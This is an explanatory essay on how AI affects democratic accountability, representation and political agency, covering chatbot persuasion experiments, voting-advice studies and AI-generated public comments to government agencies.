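# Democratic Politics under Advanced AI: Political Agency, Accountability and Representation

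## How citizens control governments, and where AI enters

Democracy is a system of government in which the people hold political power. In most modern democracies, they use it mainly by electing representatives, who make the laws, choose or supervise a government, and leave the daily work to paid officials. Citizens keep some control over all of these people because they can question them, complain about them, take them to court and eventually vote them out, and because rulers need citizens' taxes and labour.

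Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects this arrangement in several areas. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), a survey of the field for the think-tank programme Carnegie California, lists elections, public consultation, government services and social cohesion among them. How much AI changes in those areas depends on what the arrangement does, which one ordinary policy can illustrate.

### The chain of delegation

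Suppose a party campaigns on raising housing benefit, a monthly state payment that covers part of the rent of people on low incomes, and voters give the party a majority in parliament. Parliament then passes a law that raises the benefit and funds it. Such laws rarely settle every detail, so this one lets the housing minister set the income limit and decide which documents claimants must supply. The minister's civil servants draft the regulations and write guidance for local offices. In one of those offices, a caseworker checks a tenant's payslips against the income limit and writes to tell her how much, if anything, she will receive.

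Political scientists call this sequence the chain of delegation. Strøm, Müller and Bergman's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2003), a comparison of 17 West European countries, divides it into four stages: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Explanations go in the opposite direction, with the caseworker answering to her managers, the civil service to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at the next election. Everyone in the middle therefore has two roles, as the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The minister owes explanations to parliament and demands them from officials, whereas voters only demand them and the caseworker only gives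 them.

In practice, control is messier. In the United States, France and Belgium, where politicians appoint many senior officials, party leaders also informally judge those officials, and in many countries journalists do too. Elections are also an imprecise way to complain about a letter, because the tenant's one vote has to express her view of the housing benefit, the schools, the war and the candidate's character all at once.

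### Political agency

The chain starts and ends with citizens who can make up their own minds and act on their judgements. *AI and Democratic Citizenship* (Giovanola, 2026) distinguishes epistemic agency, the capacity to form beliefs autonomously and resist manipulation, from political agency, the capacity to influence collective decisions and hold power to account. "Political agency" is also used more broadly to mean citizens' capacity both to form their own political judgements and to affect, alone or together, what their society decides.

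Either half can fail while the other holds. A tenant may see that the income limit is too low but live in a country where she can't do anything to change it. A tenant in another country may have a vote that counts but cast it because of a fabricated video about benefit cheats. The words "alone or together" also matter, because a government can ignore one tenant's letter more easily than a tenants' association.

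### Accountability

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor must explain and justify what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then suffer consequences. In everyday speech the word is mostly a term of praise, and Bovens calls it "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against". His narrower definition lets an observer check whether accountability exists in a given case.

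Suppose a newspaper reports that local offices have turned away thousands of tenants who qualified for the benefit, and a parliamentary committee summons the minister. The minister is the actor and the committee is the accountability forum. The minister has to attend and give reasons for what the department did, not just publicize it as a press release would. Members can challenge weak answers and condemn what they hear. The minister may then have to resign or change the regulations, or may face only a week of bad television coverage.

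Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition of accountability. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences, even if no one ever imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen (officials who investigate citizens' complaints) often get people their money back without having the power to punish anyone.

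The narrow definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. If the department publishes its refusal rates on a website, that is transparency. The rates can help a forum, but no forum has to look at them and nobody has to respond. If the minister consults tenants before setting the income limit, that is participation, which comes before the decision and involves no judgement on it. If parliament cuts the department's budget without hearing an explanation from it, that is control.

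A forum need not have delegated anything to the actor. Courts, auditors and professional bodies are outside the chain of delegation. A court asks whether the refusals were lawful, while an auditor asks what they cost. Officials who face all these forums at once have what Bovens calls a problem of many eyes. Forums face the problem of many hands, because a dozen people in committees and several offices may have shaped the income rule, and some will have changed jobs before it went wrong. The forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual for their own part. Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to work out who did what.

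### Representation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, as still the common starting point on this subject. Pitkin began with the root meaning of "represent", which is to make present again. The tenant is not in parliament when it votes on her benefit, so someone else makes her present there. Pitkin then distinguished the different things people mean by representation.

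- **Authorisation** is the way in which a representative obtained the position, for instance by winning an election.
- **Accountability** here means that constituents can punish the representative, usually by voting for somebody else.
- **Resemblance**, which Pitkin called descriptive representation, is the degree to which the representative is like the people represented: whether she rents her home, say, or has ever claimed a benefit.
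- **Acting for others**, or substantive representation, is what the representative does on their behalf and in their interest.

She also described a symbolic kind, in which a person stands for a group as an emblem. One kind of representation can exist without another. A member who won a fair election is fully authorised even if they are lazy. A parliament with the same share of tenants as the population may still vote the benefit down, and a landlord may be its best defender. For most purposes, representation can be defined as acting on behalf of others in politics, with their authorisation and in response to their wishes or interests.

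The phrase "wishes or interests" covers two competing views of representation. Most voters in a district might oppose the higher benefit, while their member of parliament has studied the evidence and believes it will keep families out of emergency shelters. A delegate would follow the voters' expressed wishes and vote against it, while a trustee would use their own judgement about what serves the voters and vote for it. The encyclopedia associates the delegate view with James Madison and the trustee view with Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Pitkin held that each view is right about part of the concept, because someone who merely relays instructions is not really acting, and someone in serious and persistent conflict with constituents is no longer representing them.

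Andrew Rehfeld has since argued that the pair combines three separate questions: whose good representatives aim at, whose judgement they rely on, and how much the threat of losing office influences them. A representative could aim at the good of the whole country, rely on the district's judgement of what that good is, and not care about re-election.

Jane Mansbridge, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, doubts that voters should rely so heavily on threats, because threats often fail. Voters may do better to choose a representative who already shares their goals and then keep asking for reasons, with punishment held in reserve. If she is right, much depends on what voters can learn about candidates before they choose.

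Wendy Salkin describes how audiences create representatives who have no office and no mandate. If journalists ring the same campaigner every time rents rise and report her views as the views of tenants, she has become an informal representative, though no tenant chose her. Salkin distinguishes this from authorisation.

### Legitimacy and good results

Suppose that the income limit is badly wrong and that a housing economist who holds no public office knows it. She gets into the department's computer system and changes the figure. Evictions fall, the cost is small, and every later study finds that her figure was right. Her decision was wise, but nobody had authorised her to make it, and no voter could have removed her for it. Legitimacy is the right of an institution to make decisions that bind people, and a good result did not give her that right.

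The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in a Cato Unbound exchange (2006). Estlund accepts that the economists may know best, but argues that reasonable citizens can doubt a claim to expertise and should not be expected to treat a decision as authoritative merely because experts made it. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test of whether a claim to authority is generally acceptable comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan has a point about numbers alone, but his reply does little to justify the authority of the economist at the keyboard, since tenants and taxpayers who doubt her figure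 still have no way to challenge it or to stop her.

Philosophers also disagree about how much results matter to legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that some judge a decision's legitimacy by the procedure that produced it, while others judge it wholly or partly by the values the decision realises. On either view, evidence that an AI system would choose better income limits than ministers do concerns the quality of the limits, and somebody still needs the right to put them into force.

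### AI along the chain

AI could affect decisions about the housing benefit at at least four points. Before the election, a voter asks a chatbot which party would raise the benefit and what the increase would cost. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues would class this as an epistemic effect, which affects citizens' ability to make informed choices (*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, 2024). They distinguish it from material effects, on how elections and government operate, and foundational effects, on the principles beneath them. The chatbot may give her a fairer summary than any party leaflet, but it also answers so many other people that even a weak political slant could shift opinion across an electorate.

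After the election, tenants and landlords write to the ministry. AI helps people who find official letters hard to write, and it lets an organised group produce them in large numbers. Officials can also use AI to process the letters they receive. George and Klaus report that Engaged California, a state programme that collects residents' views on policy, has used Anthropic's language model Claude and other AI tools to interpret what people submitted. An official may then act on a summary written by AI rather than by citizens.

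Next, a civil servant asks a model to turn the minister's instructions into a draft regulation. Unelected people already write laws. American lobbyists have written legislation word for word, including a bill that rolled back financial reforms of 2010. The chain can stay intact with a draft written by a lobbyist or a model if the minister understands the text well enough to defend it before parliament.

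Finally, software in the local office can score the tenant's claim, for example by estimating how likely she is to have misstated her income. The caseworker formally makes the final decision, but people tend to defer to automated outputs even when other evidence gives them reason to check, a habit Giovanola discusses as automation bias. Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation, and a scoring model is neither, so any explanation has to come from the people who chose, built or relied on the model.

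American officials already use AI often. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young, which George and Klaus cite, 64 per cent of federal employees and 51 per cent of state and local employees reported using an AI application daily or several times a week. The figures cover all government work and do not show how many offices use AI to score benefit claims. Citizens see little of this use. When Carnegie California asked Californians in 2025 whether AI had improved their access to public services, 4 per cent said it had improved access significantly and 37 per cent did not know. Claimants can hardly ask officials to justify a score if they do not know that it influenced the decision on their benefits.

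### Companies with power of their own

In each of these uses AI is a tool, and someone in the chain still ought to answer for it. The companies that build the tools raise a different problem. A ministry can write its own regulations, but if it buys a language model, the developer has already decided which questions the model will decline and how it will describe a party's record, and voters never delegated those decisions. Giovanola warns of economic, infrastructural and normative power in the hands of a few unaccountable private actors. George and Klaus find the concern most acute in the United States, where AI is advanced and largely private, in contrast to China's state-led model and Europe's mixture of investment and regulation.

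AI companies are not literally unaccountable. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, writing about international organisations, list several checks that do not require elections, including courts, markets and reputation, and AI companies face all three. But market pressure comes from customers and investors, and the tenant whose claim a model scored is neither. The ministry is the customer, and she cannot take her business elsewhere.

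An AI agent is a system that carries out long sequences of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. A chatbot can tell the tenant how to appeal, while an agent can fill in the form from her documents, send it, and write to her member of parliament if no reply comes. A landlords' association could similarly use agents to run a letter-writing campaign. In January 2026 George and Klaus cited a forecast that the world market for such systems would triple within the year. By September Giovanola was describing language models as routine intermediaries between citizens and electoral choices, able to write fluent political argument and fit it to the reader's beliefs. She adds that participation through agents may become more efficient but weaken the community ties and collective organising on which democratic capacity depends.

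This raises three questions. What institutions could control powerful AI and the companies that make it? Who answers for a decision that AI has shaped, such as the one in the tenant's letter? And does AI strengthen representation by bringing people's wishes and interests closer to those who decide, or weaken it by replacing those wishes and interests with something else?

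## How AI influences citizens' political opinions

Some people now get political information from chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey from the month before the November midterm elections, 8 per cent of American adults said they were using chatbots to find out about the elections. Two-fifths of that group, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Surveys with differently worded questions have put election use as high as 40 per cent.

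A chatbot can change a user's political views by supplying claims and evidence, selecting the sources behind them, and recommending a party or candidate. The user can also come to trust the chatbot over many conversations, and may then give more weight to everything it says. Researchers have measured the effect of claims and evidence far more thoroughly than the effect of trust.

### Claims and evidence

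*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and the experiments covered 707 issues. A typical conversation moved average agreement by about 9 points on the 100-point scale. This figure doesn't measure how many people changed sides.

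The amount of information models gave explained much of the difference in how persuasive they were. Of eight strategies tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

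Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI, made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but developers' later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change the listener's opinion most, and sent that reply. With this method, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need the most expensive system, or one whose developer restricts political use.

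The methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against human professionals, judged 81 per cent of all claims accurate. The newer GPT-4o scored 62 per cent when told to use facts and 78 per cent when given other instructions. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

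Inaccurate claims don't seem to make AI models more persuasive. When researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model told to keep producing claims also produces more inaccurate ones.

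Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether AI models could change people's preferences for candidates rather than policies. In experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, they randomly assigned participants to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They report that the conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video adverts typically do. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a researcher's notes on the paper. Facts about policy persuaded people better than arguments about personality. Models that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia (2025), even though Lin and colleagues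 had instructed the models to be truthful.

### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so it matters whether AI does the job better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert humans in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The preprint comes from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

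To strengthen the human side, the researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. The table shows the average shift in policy opinions, compared with people who had a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
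| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 a conversation to 12. It is therefore hard to predict how AI would do in speech, because listeners cannot take in 300 words at once.

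People can change their opinions on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the researchers also gave participants a £1 bonus and invited them to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The researchers also found no lasting effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election.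 A conversation in the final week could matter more, and so could repeated conversations, though their combined effect is not yet known.

### Sources and voting advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want an answer rather than a debate, and that answer depends partly on which websites the chatbot can read. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied this during Japan's general election of February 2026. They sent 36,300 queries from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each voter profile included a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and most also included an opinion on the issue that mattered most to the voter. The researchers instructed the models to search the web and choose one of eleven parties.

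Voters' stated opinions largely determined which party the models recommended. If a voter opposed amending the constitution, the probability of a recommendation for the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Demographic details changed recommendation probabilities by at most 7 points. Two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party, held equally left-leaning positions on the constitution and other issues, yet all five models converged on the Communist Party. The models rarely recommended the Communists to voters who gave no opinion, so a general tendency to recommend the party doesn't explain the result.

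Miyazaki and Hall attribute it to the material the models could read. The Communist Party's website and its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, are open to all, while major Japanese news outlets block the software that AI companies use to collect web pages. The models cited the party's site more often than most others, and they often classified *Akahata* as news rather than party publicity. The two are easy to confuse because *Akahata* has a masthead, news reports and signed editorials, as other newspapers do.

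This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all of the evidence. xAI's Grok models showed the largest swings to the Communists, but they cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source. A more direct test would block the party's site and leave everything else unchanged. The study used no real voters, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

In the last days before the US midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 people ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of past conversations, its answers tilted very slightly towards the user's own party. The researchers used two other AI models to judge the slant, and they call their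 results preliminary.

A week after the vote, CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) repeated an earlier test of ChatGPT's voting advice, this time asking whom users *should have* voted for. ChatGPT now named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Before the election, 78 per cent of the voting-advice answers had cited Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles official voting information. Afterwards, none did. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense of the question. Either way, voters could not have noticed the change without an outside audit.

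A chatbot can also influence a voter without recommending anyone. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter found that Claude summarised a Californian ballot measure as giving candidates more funding choices, when she thought it was about big money in politics. Other answers are factually wrong. In The Japan News' *Voters use AI to pick candidates in upcoming polls* (2026), a reporter asked Google's Gemini which candidates in a Tokyo constituency were keen to help people raising children, and two of the four names it gave were not real candidates.

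### Companions and trust

The persuasion experiments paired strangers for a few minutes. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for friendship or romance, and a user may talk to it every day for months. It could influence political views in ways these experiments did not measure.

The argument starts with earlier persuasive technology. Broadcasts and targeted adverts send messages in one direction, and they change people's behaviour less than their critics feared. People give more weight to those they trust, and they tend to move towards the views of anyone whose approval they want. Until now, winning that trust has taken a person's time and could fail, so nobody could do it with millions of voters. An AI companion can do it at very little cost. Its operator could let it pose as a human friend, or use it to keep up a relationship that a person had started. Or a user could knowingly befriend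 an AI companion, and somebody with a political aim could later buy the company that runs it.

The concern that AI companions could manipulate users' political opinions has some support. People become attached to companions, and they confided in much simpler chatbots decades ago. But attachment is only a precondition for manipulation. It is still unknown whether a companion can use it to change political opinions, and researchers could hardly test this without manipulating people who trust the companion.

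The existing experiments give the argument mixed support. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, a difference of about 3 points. That implies the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, so one-way persuasion also worked, at least on people who had agreed to read it. Facts worked better than techniques that rely on rapport, and personalisation added little. But personalisation in those experiments meant giving the model some information about a stranger, which is a poor substitute for months of acquaintance. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 preprint that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective.

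### Outside the experiments

The experiments may overstate AI's influence in ordinary life, because the researchers paid people to take part. In the 2026 studies on policy, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to debate policy with an AI unpaid. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns. People who want information may be harder to persuade than people who have agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Green and Sevi (2025), whom Miyazaki and Hall cite, found that chatbot voting advice informed young, unaligned voters but rarely swayed them.

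The American midterms of November 2026 might have offered a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns were experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them, but most of the evidence so far concerns adverts. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on adverts made with AI, according to Wesleyan Media Project estimates reported in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists thought many of the adverts, such as one showing Democratic politicians hiding in a Trojan horse, were too absurd to work.

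The Republicans lost despite the AI adverts, but this is only weak evidence that the adverts had no effect. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the* (2026) points out that many polls had predicted the Democrats' landslide. Some Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. We can also infer little from this result about chatbots, which, unlike adverts, can answer a voter's objections.

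Rival campaigns can use the same models, and their efforts may partly cancel out, but only if both sides have similar tools and reach the same voters. As the 2026 preprint notes, the companies that supply the models could favour one side even when access is equal, by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Voters could also receive unreliable claims from both sides, and the election experiments suggest that one side's claims might be less reliable than the other's.

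AI can also leave people better informed. Luettgau and colleagues (2026, cited in Hackenburg and colleagues) found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as people's own internet searches did. That comparison matters because voters who avoid chatbots will still hear selective claims from parties, newspapers and friends.

### When persuasion serves political agency

People who change their minds because of a good argument are exercising political agency, so a 10-point shift in opinion isn't harmful in itself. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a *Science* commentary on the 2025 experiments, Argyle argues that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

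A voter who opposes a higher housing benefit might ask a chatbot what it would cost. If the chatbot gives her the official estimate, the arguments for and against, and links to its sources, she may come to support the increase. She can check what she has read and explain her reasons to a neighbour who disagrees. The political scientist Beth Simone Noveck similarly recommends in Marketplace that voters use AI to question their own views, not to make the decision for them.

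Suppose that a landlords' association secretly runs the chatbot. The chatbot gives her forty claims against the benefit in ten minutes, and a quarter of them are false. Her opinion may move just as far, but the association has steered it by hiding its motive and giving her claims she had no time to check. Correcting the errors would help but wouldn't fully restore her agency, because the association would still have chosen every fact she heard. An AI companion she trusted could steer her opinion in the same way, but more slowly.

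Citizens can't protect themselves from a model's false claims just by paying closer attention. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that the model had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Whether citizens hear the truth will therefore depend largely on the people who build and deploy these models.

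## What officials can learn from public messages that AI can write

Between elections, citizens can tell officials what they want by writing to representatives, signing petitions and answering consultations, in which a public body publishes a proposal and invites comments. Officials read these messages for their content. For example, a tenant may point out that the housing office misreads weekly payslips. Officials also count the messages, because people who care little about an issue seldom make the effort to write. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that this effort has long made mail a strong signal of how much an issue matters to the public. AI removes most of that effort by writing the messages for people.

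### Why cheap letters are weaker evidence

Suppose a housing minister plans to lower the income limit for housing benefit. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that public concern about the plan is broad. Then thousands of letters arrive. Before AI, she would have put the probability of such a flood at 0.6 if concern was broad and at only 0.05 if it wasn't, because a few organisers could rarely produce so many letters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate:

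(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 75 per cent

Now suppose that anyone can produce letters with AI. A flood becomes a little more likely when concern is broad, at 0.7, and far more likely when it isn't, at 0.5. The same thousands of letters now give:

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.14 ÷ 0.54 = 26 per cent

The letters used to be 12 times as likely if concern was broad as if it wasn't, but now they are only 1.4 times as likely. An empty inbox is also weaker evidence than it was. It used to lower the minister's estimate of the chance of broad concern to just under 10 per cent, and now lowers it only to 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a loss that falls on people such as a tenant who spends an evening writing her own letter. She makes as much effort as before, but her letter counts for less because the minister can't tell it from one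 written by AI.

Sending messages to officials was getting easier even before language models. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on internet regulation in 2017, one campaign produced more than 8 million comments and a single student produced 7 million with a script. Analysts caught both easily because only 6 per cent of the 21.7 million comments were unique. A language model can word every comment differently, so a search for duplicates would not catch comments written this way.

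### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters as real ones. They asked students to write left- and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They compared reply rates, reasoning that a busy office wouldn't answer a clearly robotic message.

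Legislators answered the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. Legislators answered the AI's emails slightly more often on education, though that difference could have been chance, and about 4 points less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

A reply shows that an office thought a message worth answering, but not that the legislator took it as evidence of wider opinion or changed a vote because of it. Some recipients also noticed mistakes, such as "Rebecca Johnson" describing herself as a single father in one letter. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but officials now have more reason to look for them.

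### The South Coast emails

The best-documented recent case is weaker evidence of AI-written comments than its headlines suggest. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, rejected fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters by 7 votes to 5. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but before this vote it received more than 20,000 emails against the fees through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

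The district's security team asked a small sample of senders whether the emails were theirs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). Five people answered, and three said they knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample of all the senders, the result would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the emails being forged. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten. He also said AI did not write the letters in this campaign, but cited confidentiality agreements when the newspaper asked how CiviClick had produced them.

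It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said so in a sponsored interview, quoted in Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. The board also faced other pressures, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about cost. One changed vote would have tied the board, so even a small influence could have mattered.

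Clevinger said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If every email was genuine, roughly 4 per cent of those people had agreed to send one. The board could see the 20,000 people who objected, but not the other 480,000 or so who were contacted and, for whatever reason, did not object.

People elsewhere have made similar complaints. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area disowned letters sent in their names about another air-quality rule, and that the business group behind that campaign also denied using AI. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by critics of these campaigns, reports that some North Carolina residents told elected officials they knew nothing of emails sent in their names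 supporting a gas pipeline. In all three places, the best-supported charge is that somebody used real people's names without permission. A campaign can do that without AI, though AI makes the forgeries harder to spot.

### Who can now write

Letters were a biased measure of public concern even before AI could write them. A retired lawyer can write a good letter to the ministry in half an hour, while a tenant who cleans offices at night and speaks English as a second language might need her whole day off, and might give up. Officials who judge concern by the number of letters overestimate it among people who find writing easy and underestimate it among everyone else.

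AI can help to correct this. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a Californian bill on AI in public comment, accepts that AI helps people draft comments, prepare testimony and request information, and that it may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. The committee does not say how many people AI has helped in this way. In the minister's calculation, these people are the reason the probability of a flood when concern is broad rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

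Chatbots may also improve the messages a minister reads. If a tenant tells a chatbot that the housing office treated four weekly payslips as four monthly ones, and the chatbot turns this into a clear paragraph, officials can check the complaint against the tenant's file, no matter who chose the words. One such letter may be more useful than 20,000 that only express opposition. The chatbot does harm if it invents details, because a real person would then be sending the minister a false report.

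### Overload and automated sorting

Public bodies have to respond to many of the messages they receive, and a request that takes seconds to write with AI may take a clerk hours to answer. Large numbers of such messages can therefore overwhelm public bodies even when nobody is deceived. Californian agencies have 10 days to respond to a request for public records. The vice mayor of Vacaville, a Californian city, told the Los Angeles Times that AI-generated requests were slowing the city's answers to other residents.

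The British service Objector scans planning applications, ranks possible grounds for objection by their likely impact, and writes letters and speeches to the planning committee. Its designers, Hannah and Paul George, estimate that they spent hundreds of hours on the planning process when they opposed converting a building near their home into a mosque. Objector helps other residents prepare objections in minutes, but planning officers then have to work through them.

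Governments can also use AI to read public messages. George and Klaus reported that California has used Claude to interpret residents' submissions. In a typical procedure, a model reads a sample of the submissions and proposes a list of themes, officials correct the list, and the model assigns every submission to one or more themes. To measure the model's accuracy, staff sort some of the same submissions without seeing its answers and compare the results.

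An overall accuracy score can be misleading. If 100 of 10,000 replies mention misread payslips and the model misses 40 of them but makes no other errors, it still classifies 99.6 per cent of the replies correctly on this theme, because nearly all of them don't mention payslips. Officials therefore need to know, for each theme, what share of the relevant replies the model found and what share of the replies it selected were relevant.

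Williamson's *AI in parliaments* proposes similar sorting for British MPs' mail, so that urgent messages get prompt attention. He wants people to review the AI's recommendations but gives no error rates. AI can also draft replies. According to the GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, a 2023 study by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch shows that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. But if AI writes both the letter and the reply, the constituent may trust her representative more even though the representative has learned nothing from her.

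Sorting replies with a model also doesn't make their number better evidence of public opinion. If the model reports that 80 per cent of replies opposed the plan, a fabricated campaign can skew that figure just as it could if a person had read the replies. A summary of the distinct arguments, with an example of each, is harder to skew with fabricated replies.

### Checking senders, sampling and meeting in person

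California responded to the South Coast emails with Senate Bill 1159, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026. The bill forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). It also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may request records or comment under seven state laws. People may still use AI for their own messages if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

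The ban might not have covered the campaign that prompted it, if CiviClick is right that AI did not write the South Coast letters. The law also lets agencies check for AI with tools that developers must provide under an earlier act. According to the committee, these tools cover audio, images and video, so they could detect a fake speaker at an online meeting but not a fake letter.

Software that detects AI-written text can flag as many letters from real people as from bots, even when it is fairly accurate. Kreps and Kriner reported accuracy of close to 90 per cent in 2023. Suppose a detector is wrong about one letter in ten, and 1,000 of 10,000 letters come from bots. It will correctly flag 900 of those, along with 900 letters from real people. In practice, many of the letters it correctly identifies as AI-written may also come from people who used AI to say what they meant.

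Public bodies can instead check who is writing, or stop relying on whoever chooses to write. Each method restores something different.

| Response | What it restores | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Confidence that the named person sent the message | People without documents, or with reason to stay anonymous |
| Proof of personhood | A limit of one message per person | People without the required document, device or body scan |
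| Random sample | An estimate of how common a view is | Small groups, and anyone not selected |
| In-person hearing | Visible effort, and the chance to ask questions | Shift workers, carers, and people who can't easily travel |

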